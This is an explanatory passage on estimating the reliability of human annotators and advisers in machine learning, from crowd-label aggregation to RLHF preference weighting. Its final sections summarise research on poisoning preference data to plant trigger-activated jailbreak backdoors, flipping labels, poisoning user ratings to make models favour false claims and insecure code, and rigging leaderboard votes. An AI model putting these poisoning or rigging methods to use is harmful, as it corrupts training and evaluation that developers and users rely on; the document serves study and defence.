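By the fourth guess, Ann's lone votes are slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The estimated accuracies eventually settle at 95% for Ann and 70% for each of the others. If those estimates are correct, the final labels are right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the majority vote.

The information comes from how often each pair agrees. Two people with accuracies a and b who err independently agree on a yes-or-no question with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), a formula that appears in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018). Ann agrees with each of the other two on 68 comments, but those two agree with each other on only 58. Accuracies of 95% for Ann and 70% for each of the others produce exactly these figures.

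Accuracies of 5%, 30% and 30%, with every true label reversed, fit the sources' labels as well as accuracies of 95%, 70% and 70%. This is another identifiability problem. Starting from a majority vote leads to the higher accuracies, but this assumes a *reliable majority*, meaning that honest, informative sources outnumber those that are systematically wrong.

The example also assumes that abusive and acceptable comments are equally common and equally hard to label. The full method estimates how common each true label is, and gives each person a table of how often they choose each answer for each true label. For example, a cautious moderator might mark half of all abusive comments as abusive, but only 2% of acceptable ones. The odds of abuse then rise 25-fold when she says "abusive" but fall only by about half when she says "acceptable", a difference that a single accuracy figure would not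 show.

### When sources share their errors

Now suppose that Ben and Cat share the same misconceptions and so make identical mistakes. Each is still right on 70 comments, but they agree with each other on all 100 and with Ann on 68. Measured against the majority vote, Ben and Cat score 100% and Ann scores 68%. A perfect score has unlimited weight, so the second guess is the same as the first and the procedure stops. Ann, the best annotator, now has the lowest score, and only 70% of the final labels are right.

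As with copied labels, only outside information can show whether Ben and Cat share a mistake or an insight. On 20 comments with known labels, Ann would get about 19 right, and Ben and Cat about 14 each.

People also use an adviser's agreement with them to judge its accuracy. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, ran nine experiments with 360 people, who tried out two computerised advisers and then chose between them. In one experiment, people judged which of two boxes held more dots and never learned the answers. Both advisers were right 71% of the time, but one agreed with people's first answers 77% of the time and the other 52%. People chose the more agreeable adviser 61% of the time.

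In a similar task about historical dates, people chose the agreeable adviser 63% of the time without feedback and 52% of the time when they learned the right answers, though the difference could be due to chance. Feedback had a clearer effect when one adviser was accurate and the other merely agreeable. People who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate adviser, while the choices of those without it varied widely.

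Jaquiery and Yeung point out that using agreement to judge how far to trust an adviser can be sensible. A person who does better than chance will agree more often with a more accurate adviser, provided that their errors are independent. If they share a bias, the person will trust the adviser too much.

### Learning from advice and its results

An agent that acts in the world has evidence that Ann's employer lacks, because it can see how its actions turn out. An early method, policy shaping, used this evidence to choose actions but not to assess the adviser. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, let a teacher call each of an agent's actions right or wrong. They calculate the probability that an action is the best one in a given situation as

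C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

C is the teacher's assumed consistency, or how often their comments are correct, and Δ is the number of "right" comments on that action minus the number of "wrong" ones. With C at 0.8 and Δ at 2, the probability is 94%. This is the log-odds rule again, with each comment adding or subtracting ln(C/(1 − C)), so five "right" comments and three "wrong" ones count the same as two "right" comments alone.

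The agent multiplies these probabilities by its own estimates from experience. If experience gives the first of two possible actions a 30% chance of being better and feedback gives it a 94% chance, the combined estimate is 87%.

Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. A score of 0 meant no improvement over an agent without a teacher. When the teacher commented on every action and was always right, policy shaping scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, while the best rival method scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher commented half the time and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still led on Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but trailed on Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

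The formula's accuracy depends on the assumed C. If a teacher is actually right 55% of the time, two net approvals justify 60% confidence, but an agent that assumes 80% will be 94% confident. Justifying 94% confidence would take 14 net approvals from this teacher.

CLUE, which Love, Ajoodha and Rosman describe in *Should I Trust You?*, estimates the reliability of several advisers as the agent learns. It works in four steps:

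1. The agent meets a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which improves its estimates of what each action is worth.
2. Advisers may then say which action would have been best there. The agent checks each recommendation against its own estimates.
3. If x of an adviser's n recommendations have passed this check, the estimated reliability is (x + 1)/(n + 2). A new adviser therefore starts at 50%, and one who passes nine checks out of ten reaches 83%.
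4. When the situation recurs, the agent combines the advice it has received about it, weighted by reliability, to find the action most likely to be best. It follows that advice with a probability equal to its confidence in it, and otherwise acts on its own. Below a set level of confidence, it ignores the advice.

With two possible actions, step 4 is the log-odds rule. With more than two, agreement between advisers is stronger evidence, because independent advisers who are wrong rarely pick the same wrong action. If two advisers who are each 60% reliable recommend the same one of two actions, that action has a 69% probability of being best. If they recommend the same one of eight, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other seven, the probability rises to 94%.

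Love and colleagues ran CLUE in 100 simulated environments, each with 1,024 situations and eight actions, for 80,000 trials. With one adviser who was always right, CLUE learned faster than an agent without advice but more slowly than an agent that obeyed every recommendation. With one adviser who was always wrong, CLUE did about as well as the agent without advice, while the obedient agent never learned to act well. CLUE learned faster still from a mixed panel of seven advisers and estimated their reliability as follows.

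| True reliability | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final estimate | 11% | 18% | 29% | 47% | 65% | 75% | 82% |

The agent ranks the sources correctly, but its estimates of how far to trust them are too close to the middle of the range. One likely reason is that the agent checks the first recommendations when it knows little about its environment, and those early checks still count towards its estimates.

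Checking advice against rewards can expose an error that all the advisers share, which comparing them with one another can't do. The experiments didn't test this, because the simulated advisers picked their wrong answers at random. CLUE assumes that an adviser is equally reliable in every situation, so it would average a nurse's reliability on medicines with her reliability on wheelchair repairs.

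### Annotator reliability in language-model training

A chatbot's developer rarely sees how an answer turned out, so methods for language models mostly rely on agreement among annotators. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the Dawid–Skene method to preference comparisons with three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or they are tied. They drop the comparisons that the method classifies as ties, then give more weight in training to those on which reliable annotators agree. With equally reliable annotators and a typical setting, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51.

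Their main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. They used it to train Llama-3-8B, a small language model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. After an adjustment for length, an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a stronger model 38.3% of the time, up from 35.6% with ordinary DPO. Most results with other models and training methods also improved, but a few got slightly worse.

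Reliability estimates seem to account for much of this gain. When the researchers kept the weighting but replaced the Dawid–Skene labels with ordinary votes, the figure fell back to 35.8%. But 29% of comparisons were ties under the Dawid–Skene labels, compared with 12% under ordinary votes, so some of the benefit may come from discarding disputed comparisons.

A second dataset had no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated the ratings in each position on the list as if they came from one person. Most scores still rose, which makes it harder to credit the gains to knowing which people to trust, although they did find systematic differences between the positions. Even with real identities, most people with very low reliability scores had labelled few items.

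Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model itself as a second opinion. They calculate the probability that a label is correct as

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here η is the annotator's estimated reliability, and p is the probability, according to the model in training, that the answer the annotator chose is the better one. If η is 0.9 and p is 0.5, w is 0.9. If p is only 0.05, w falls to 0.32, and training then pushes the model more against the label than towards it. The estimate of the annotator's reliability then moves towards the average w of their labels, and the cycle repeats.

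The method can catch obvious mistakes. One prompt asked for only a category number, but the answer labeled as better in the dataset gave the number and then rambled through unrelated problems. The method estimated a 4% chance that this label was correct.

When Cao and colleagues estimated each annotator's reliability separately on MultiPref, the length-adjusted figure rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B, another small model. The largest gain in the paper, 7.0 points, came from data without annotator identities, where they used a single reliability for the whole dataset. They didn't try a single reliability on MultiPref, so it's unclear how much telling the annotators apart contributed.

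They prove that the method finds the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are correct. They acknowledge that a badly wrong model may be confident in incorrect labels. The method gives less weight to annotators who regularly contradict the model, whether they are careless or are correcting a mistake that the model shares with the other annotators. This can have the same effect as confirmation bias in a person who trusts only the advisers who agree with her.

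In a controlled test, the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities when the researchers added random errors to the labels. Because these errors were random, the test doesn't show what would happen with a shared bias.

### Choosing whom to ask

A system that knows how reliable its sources are can also use that knowledge before it collects feedback. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that at each step either acts or pays a teacher to compare two items. The agent tracks how likely each possible set of values is, and plans ahead to decide when a question is worth its cost and which teacher to ask.

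Each teacher has a rationality parameter β, and the agent can estimate the teachers' relative β values by asking them all to compare the same two items. Under the choice model, β times the difference in value between the items equals ln(p/(1 − p)), the weight from the start of this section. If one teacher picks the better item 73% of the time and another 88%, the second has twice the β of the first. The comparisons determine only this ratio, not β itself, but the ratio is enough to rank the teachers.

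A less reliable teacher is sometimes the better one to ask. In the paper's example, a system recommends conferences to a student without knowing how much the student values each type of paper. The best conference depends on whether applied papers are worth 8 or 6 to the student. Benchmark papers are worth 5, so a perfectly reliable professor prefers applied papers either way, and her answer doesn't help. A less reliable professor, with a β of 1, would prefer applied papers 95% of the time if they are worth 8 and 73% of the time if they are worth 6, so his repeated answers would show which value is right.

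The noisy professor in the example, though, has a β of 0.01, so his answers are almost random. The system would need roughly 40,000 of them to tell the two cases apart.

In simulations of 1,000 steps, the agent earned more when it chose its teachers than when it was given one at random. With random teachers, it usually failed to find the best conference. It also beat simpler methods that gathered feedback for a fixed period, but the comparison was lopsided because those methods had to rely on the professor with a β of 0.01. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of β could lead a system to stop asking some groups of people for feedback, and so to collect little evidence that might correct the estimates.

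### When a plain majority is enough

If all sources are equally accurate, the log-odds rule gives them equal weights and becomes a majority vote. Estimating separate weights can then only add error. Suppose several annotators are each right 75% of the time, and the developer tests each on ten questions. By luck, one might get nine right and others six. If the developer set weights from these scores, the one who got nine right would outvote five of those who got six.

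Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, compared majority voting with nine established aggregation methods and a new one of their own on 19 real datasets. Majority voting had an average accuracy of 82.0%, Dawid–Skene 83.1% and the best methods 83.5%. Only two of the nine established methods averaged below majority voting, although they write that most did worse. The gains were small, and only one of the nine was significantly more accurate than majority voting at the 5% level. That method took more than three hours on the largest dataset, compared with 3.5 seconds for majority voting.

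Most of these datasets had at least five labels per item, and crowdwork sites screen out many poor workers, so there was little left to correct. Some datasets also had too few labels per worker. In one with five categories, 461 workers gave an average of 3.7 labels each, while the full Dawid–Skene method must estimate 20 error rates for every worker. The method did well on images of birds and faces and on judgements of search results, where workers made different kinds of mistakes in different categories.

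Li and colleagues designed their own method for this ordinary kind of data. It tied for the highest average accuracy and ran in seconds. It also guarantees every worker a minimum positive weight, which protects a worker with few labels from an unlucky start but also lets someone who is wrong on purpose keep some influence.

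## Estimating how far to trust a single judgement

Suppose a nurse answers questions about medicines correctly 95% of the time and questions about wheelchair repairs 55% of the time. If she answers equally many of each, her overall accuracy is 75%, and the log-odds rule gives all her answers a weight of 1.10. Her answers about medicines should have a weight of 2.94, and those about wheelchairs only 0.20. A mechanic who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, so a system with one score per person would give the nurse's answer about a wheelchair more weight than his.

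A careful person may be reliable about almost everything and still get one kind of question wrong. Horter and colleagues give the example of Linda, a bright former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

To estimate how reliable a single judgement is, a system can again use other people's labels or the results of following advice, or it can use a separate judge.

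### Skill and difficulty

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, use other people's labels. Their model, GLAD, gives each annotator a skill and each item an easiness:

P(label is correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−skill × easiness))

An item's easiness is always above zero. (The paper calls it β, but it is not the rationality parameter.) An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 55% on an item with an easiness of 0.1. Someone with a skill of 0 is guessing, and someone with a negative skill is usually wrong. Expectation-maximisation estimates the annotators' skills, the easiness of each item and the true labels together.

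Skill times easiness is the log-odds that a label is right, so it is also the weight the label gets in a vote. A hard item shrinks every annotator's weight by the same factor, so the same label still wins. Difficulty still matters for estimating skill, because a model that ignores it can rate a poor annotator almost as highly as an expert after a long run of easy items.

One of the paper's simulations shows this. Fifty annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them hard. Everyone was right about the easy images, while good annotators were right about 95% of the hard ones and bad annotators about 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the final labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid–Skene method and 11.2% for a majority vote. (The paper describes 25 good annotators for each bad one, but a majority of such a crowd would almost never be wrong. The results fit 25 bad annotators for each good one.)

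Over all the images, a good annotator is right 97.5% of the time and a bad one 77%, so the log-odds rule makes a good annotator's vote worth three votes from bad annotators. On the hard images, the only ones in dispute, it is worth 18.

GLAD also did better than a majority vote with real annotators. Twenty crowd workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, and two certified experts provided the answer key. GLAD matched the key on 78% of the photographs, while a majority vote matched it on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Answering "no" every time would have matched 64%.

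But GLAD still gives the nurse a single skill score. If her score is higher than the mechanic's, the model predicts that she will do better than him on every item, including wheelchairs.

### Teachers with different specialities

A model can represent both people correctly if it has a separate reliability for each person on each subject. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) does this by giving each teacher a separate β for each category of question. With 20 teachers and ten categories, a system has to estimate 200 numbers rather than 20 from the same amount of feedback. Yan (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, instead lets an annotator's reliability vary with the data they are looking at.

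*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) measured how much a system could gain from knowing its teachers' specialities. Four simulated teachers compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, and each was reliable only on clips close to its own speciality. The agent had to balance a pole on a cart in one task and make a simulated figure walk in the other. A perfect score was 1,000.

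| Teacher | Clips to compare | Pole on a cart | Walking figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Those the reward model is unsure about | 396 | 259 |
| Most reliable | Those the reward model is unsure about | 756 | 890 |
| Most reliable | Similar clips | 580 | 950 |
| Most reliable | A mixture of both criteria | 794 | 939 |

Each score is the average of only five runs. Scores for the pole varied so much between runs that luck may explain part of the gain, but the improvement in walking is too large to be explained by luck.

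The choice of clips matters because some comparisons suit none of the teachers. Neither the nurse nor the mechanic is well placed to judge whether an answer about doses is better than one about brakes. Similar clips are more likely to fall within one person's speciality, but the system may learn little from comparing them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest this is why similar clips lowered the score for the pole.

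The system had each teacher's true β for every comparison, so the results show how useful that information would be if it were available. Real teachers' β values are unknown, and the researchers report that their early attempts to estimate them suggested this would be difficult.

According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), Czempin and colleagues estimated expertise from the data in 2025 by training a neural network on existing comparisons. The network learned the scores together with a β for each annotator that depends on the situation. Their main set-up assumes that no annotator is adversarial, and it uses a trusted subset of the data to decide which version of the trained model to keep, so someone still has to vouch for that subset.

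### Advice that is wrong only in some situations

An agent that receives rewards can use them to find out where an adviser goes wrong. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, calculate trust separately for each situation from three signs:

- The adviser should be consistent. If eight of the last ten pieces of advice in a situation named the same action, that action scores 0.6. If only half did, it scores 0.
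- The advice should have worked. The agent compares the best total reward it has earned after this advice with the best totals after other advice.
- The adviser should not hesitate. Slow responses and a lot of facial movement lower the score.

The lowest of the three scores becomes the agent's trust in the advice, so one bad sign is enough to make it doubtful.

In a simulation, an agent had to cross a small grid without walking into a fire. Its adviser was right on every square but one. The researchers compared their method with one that gradually shifts from advice to the agent's own experience in all situations at once. When the wrong advice varied, consistency and past rewards were enough for the agent to learn faster than with the other method or without advice. When the adviser always made the same mistake, these two signals gave no advantage over the other method, and both methods were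 slower than learning without advice.

Adding hesitation made the method the fastest again, but the simulated adviser hesitated on 95% of the wrong advice. When half of the wrong advice came without hesitation, the agent learned more slowly than with no adviser.

Real advisers can be wrong without hesitating. Scherf and colleagues asked 28 people to help a robot sort blue and orange objects into boxes. The robot had to sort by weight, which only it could sense, but coloured labels on the boxes encouraged people to sort by colour. People gave wrong advice more often about which box to use than about fetching and grasping objects. When nobody told them the results, they typically took 1.60 seconds to choose a box and 1.81 seconds to give the other advice. Judging by speed would therefore have made their worst advice look slightly more reliable than the rest. Consistency and past rewards still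 helped, and the robot learned faster from this advice than with the rival method.

In another task, the same people knew that weight mattered. They typically took 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object and 1.17 seconds for a familiar one. Response time seems to show whether people doubt themselves, which is useful only if they tend to be wrong when in doubt. Facial movements were less informative, and the researchers had to leave out seven people because the software couldn't read bearded faces well.

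A system can also simply ask advisers how sure they are. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, divide an adviser's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and calculate

probability = belief + prior probability × uncertainty

If an adviser reports a belief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.3 about a claim with a prior probability of 25%, the claim's estimated probability rises to 67.5%. If the adviser is completely uncertain, it stays at 25%. Dagenais and David found that even uncertain advice substantially improved learning. However, the method depends on people knowing the limits of their knowledge, and those who confidently sorted by colour would probably have reported little uncertainty.

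### Weighting a comparison by its probable bias

*Reliability-aware preference learning*, which Singhal and colleagues published in 2025, estimates how reliable each preference comparison is and weights it accordingly when training the reward model. In an earlier workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024), Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan blamed unreliable annotators for much of reward models' preference for length and agreement over factual accuracy. According to Horter and colleagues, the earlier version estimated reliability from the difficulty of the question, using signs such as clicks and time spent.

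Horter and colleagues object that a weight based on the question treats everyone who answers it alike. If three people in four are wrong about Linda, giving the question less weight also gives less weight to the person who got it right, and the ratio is still three to one. They therefore judge the answer that the annotator chose. A language model estimates D, the probability that this choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the comparison gets the weight

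β = logistic(k(θ − D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k sets how sharply β falls around that point. On the larger dataset, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. With these values, a choice with a D of 0.2 has a β of 0.998 and one with a D of 0.6 has a β of 0.002, so the formula comes close to either keeping or discarding each comparison.

Suppose the three people who are wrong about Linda each get a D of 0.6, and the person who is right gets 0.2. If the reward model starts with equal scores for both answers, each comparison shifts the scores in proportion to its β. The three wrong choices have a combined weight of 0.007 and the right one has a weight of 0.998, so the model comes to favor the minority's answer. This would happen even if the judge saw only a small difference, such as a D of 0.44 for the wrong choices and 0.36 for the right one, because the right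 choice would still have more than three times the weight of each wrong one.

The larger dataset, CogBias, has about 29,000 multiple-choice questions designed to reveal 29 biases. For each question, the researchers paired the least biased answer with the most biased one and created three labels favouring the more biased answer for every label favouring the less biased one. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, was the judge. The researchers then used the weighted comparisons to train a related model, Mistral-7B, with RLHF.

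The trained model chose the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. The table also gives the results for a fixed β and for other mixtures of labels.

| Sound labels : biased labels | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 : 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 : 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Random for each question | 49.3% | 83.7% |

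Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so the method did little better than chance when biased labels outnumbered sound ones five to one, and the untrained model did worse than chance.

The method also worked with a different base model, Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 60.0%. To check that the training hadn't damaged other abilities, the researchers tested the Mistral model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods. Its score fell by half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. This suggests that the training did little harm to truthfulness, but a single test is weak evidence about general ability.

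A smaller dataset had 205 questions about eight biases, but only 21 of the questions were in the test. Accuracy was 49% with the judge's β, about 10% with a fixed β and about 41% before training. The improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance, but the improvement over a fixed β is too large to be. The results also support the objection to judging the question alone, since accuracy was 9.4% when β depended only on the question and 54.6% when it depended only on the chosen answer.

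The researchers then gave the model trained on this small dataset 100 CogBias questions about anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on a first number or impression. It answered 44.3% correctly, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. This suggests it learned something general about anchoring, though it still did worse than guessing.

### When the judge can't see the bias

The overall figure is 67.6%, but results differed greatly between biases. For each of the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the method raised accuracy by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

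Models with a fixed β were right less than 2% of the time on average, so a poor judge could hardly have made the results worse. Horter and colleagues still find it encouraging that one didn't. On those four biases, the trained model was probably much less accurate than before training.

They also tested the effect of random mistakes by adding noise to D until the judge was right only 57% of the time, then recalculating β. When the judge was right, the average weight gap in favour of sound choices was still 1.12 times the gap in favour of biased choices when it was wrong. They conclude that the method tolerates a noisy judge. However, they didn't retrain a model with these weights, and a slight advantage isn't enough when biased labels outnumber sound ones by three to one. The method's failure on the four biases that the judge could barely recognise is more direct evidence.

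The judge also needed some known answers. For certain biases it tended to pick the sound answer as the biased one, so the researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to decide whether to reverse its scores. With so few examples, a judge that is right 60% of the time will get fewer than half of them right about 13% of the time, and the researchers would then reverse its scores by mistake. They also used known answers to choose k and θ.

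The researchers constructed the biased labels without annotators. Each pair contained one answer they had already classified as biased and one they had classified as sound. Real annotators may choose an answer partly because of a bias and partly for a good reason, such as preferring a longer explanation that is also clearer. The experiments don't show what D the judge would give such a choice, or whether a low β would be appropriate.

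### Who vouches for the judge

Every CogBias question in the main experiment had the same mixture of three biased labels and one sound one, so all the information about which questions people had got right came from the judge rather than the labels. The judge could identify the biased answer in 82% of pairs, so a developer could have ignored the annotators and trained the model on the judge's own choices. Horter and colleagues didn't compare their method with this simpler one. With real data, annotators would sometimes have knowledge that the judge lacks, and weighting their choices would preserve it as long as the judge didn't misclassify those choices as biased.

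The developer now has to trust the judge, which learned partly from people and may have the same biases. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that language models pick up human biases in training, but expect them to recognise a bias more easily than they avoid it. That is plausible for textbook cases like Linda, which probably appear in the judge's training data along with an explanation of the bias. It is less likely for an authoritative answer with a subtle factual error, which the judge could overrate for the same reason that the annotators did.

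Agreement between models doesn't prove that a judgement is correct either. On the smaller dataset, one language model selected the answer that best fitted each bias, and another, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, then identified 98% of these answers as the more biased ones. The two models may agree partly because they use similar criteria for bias.

Examples with known answers are a better check. The 20 examples per bias come to 580 for all of CogBias, which takes much less work than relabelling 29,000 questions. But a developer can write such examples only for a bias already identified, and only where there is a right answer.

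Even a good judge can only make a comparison count for less, because β never falls below zero. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead adapt direct preference optimisation to allow for labels that may be the reverse of what the person intended, with a probability that depends on the comparison. This can recover information from a reversed label, but mistaking a sincere choice for a reversed one may teach the model the opposite of what the person wanted.

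Horter and colleagues worry that letting a language model decide what people really prefer, despite what they said, risks paternalism. They say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally, and this is true of their datasets. In ordinary use, though, the judge would score every comparison, and a sincere preference that it rated at 0.6 would lose almost all its weight.

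## Adversarial advice and the defences against it

An adversarial source gives wrong feedback on purpose. Unlike a careless annotator, who makes mistakes wherever her attention slips, she can pick the questions on which a wrong answer does the most harm, and can change her behaviour once she knows how the developer checks her feedback.

Some adversaries are much easier to detect than others. Suppose an honest annotator answers two-choice questions correctly 95% of the time, and a developer gives every annotator the same 1,000 questions with known answers. When an adversary lies, she gives the opposite of the answer she believes. The last column shows the log-odds weight corresponding to her average score.

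| Behaviour | Average accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 95% | 2.94 |
| Always lies | 5% | −2.94 |
| Lies about one topic, which makes up 2% of the questions | 93% | 2.62 |
| Honest for 900 questions, then lies for 100 | 86% | 1.82 |

The average score identifies only annotators who always give the wrong answer, and their negative weight reverses their votes. These annotators may have misread the instructions rather than been hostile. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama et al., 2022) describes workers who ticked junk mail when the instructions asked them to tick normal mail.

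The adversary who lies about one topic looks almost like an honest annotator. A separate score for each topic would expose her, but only if the developer tested that topic. The adversary who turns dishonest after 900 questions still has a weight of 1.82 after 100 lies, more than four times the weight of an honest annotator who is right 60% of the time. A score based on her last 50 answers would react sooner, but it would also lower the weights of honest annotators after a run of bad luck.

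An adversary can also pose as many people. Her accounts always agree, so a method that judges sources by their agreement can overrate them, just as it overrated Ben and Cat when they made the same mistakes. Testing the accounts on questions with known answers exposes them if they lie constantly, but not if they lie about a single topic.

### Poisoned preference data

*Poisoning* means putting wrong feedback into a model's training data. It can create a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested whether an annotator could plant a backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr took about 42,500 comparisons in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. In a small share, they added a trigger to the prompt and reversed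 the choice. The table shows how often the resulting reward model gave the safer answer the higher score.

| Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A developer who tested the reward model on ordinary prompts would not notice the poisoning. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 210 comparisons, was enough to make the model prefer the harmful answer more than half the time when the trigger was present. Honest annotators supplied the other 99.5%, but none of their prompts contained the trigger, so they gave no labels that contradicted the adversary's.

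Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the chatbot was harder and required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons. When the poisoned prompts all concerned murder, 3% was enough, but the backdoor then worked mostly on that topic. Rando and Tramèr call RLHF surprisingly robust and think that 5% may be impractical for an attacker. They also made assumptions that favour the attacker, such as that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning. Their chatbots had 7 and 13 billion parameters and were equally vulnerable, but that range is too narrow to infer much about larger models.

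The number of wrong labels an attacker needs also depends on what she can change. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes adversaries who add new comparisons from those who can only flip existing labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that an annotator who can only flip labels is the most realistic threat, and cites experiments in which existing defences gave limited protection. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), an attacker who chooses carefully which labels to flip may need only a few, while one who adds comparisons may need many.

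### Ratings from ordinary users

Some developers also train on ratings from the public, as OpenAI did for its GPT-4o update. Users can't write the model's answers, but they can prompt it in ways that sometimes produce a false statement and then approve it.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated this with a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. Before training, the model chose a false claim about an imaginary animal over the correct statement 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the prompts. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so the test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

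Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. Rando and Tramèr suggest the opposite, because doubling the training time at 3% poisoning produced a weaker backdoor than 5% poisoning did. The findings may differ because Hillel and colleagues' ordinary ratings mostly concerned unrelated subjects, so adding more of them didn't contradict the false claims. Rando and Tramèr's honest comparisons concerned the same kind of harmful request as the poisoned ones.

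The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It mostly kept to the truth about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of its answers were false. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's programs after just 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it deny something it knows. The results also depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, the attack succeeded only 11% of the time on the multiple-choice test.

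### Votes on public leaderboards

Manipulated feedback can also make a finished model look better than it is. On leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then ranks the models by fitting the choice formula, with β set to 1, to everyone's votes.

Hiding the models' names from voters is a weak protection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple classifiers recognised a given model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. It then simulates an attacker who votes for that model whenever it appears, adding these votes to 1.7 million real ones. Raising a model in the top five by one place took between 322 and 1,236 extra votes. Raising one from fifth to first took 3,127, less than 0.2% of the total. But the attacker would have to submit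 about 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes, because the leaderboard picks the pairs of models at random.

An attacker who also votes on pairs that don't include the target model needs fewer votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds could be enough. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the choice formula in effect ranks models by a *Borda count*, which scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others. So if the target's closest rival loses to a weak third model, the rival's score drops and the target can overtake it without being in that comparison.

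Fleisig and colleagues tested several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 votes for 55 models.

| Manipulation | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Casting extra votes that help the target, up to 10% of the total | 20 places |
| Adding prompts in a language that suits the target, up to 10% of the total | 15 places |
| Entering ten copies of some other model that the target tends to beat | 15 places |
| Adding both copies and prompts | 45 places |

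Smaller gains were cheap. Many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2% extra votes.

The attack through prompts is the hardest to detect because it manipulates only which questions people answer and needs no dishonest votes. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added existing comparisons in Hungarian, with the votes real users had cast. A score for each voter's reliability can't expose this, since every voter picked the answer they thought was better.

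Other researchers have looked for the votes that most affect a leaderboard's ranking. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three votes out of 57,477 changed the top model, while randomly chosen changes hardly affected the ranking. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), deleting two votes was enough to change the top model. In both votes, a user had preferred a much weaker model to a version of GPT-4.

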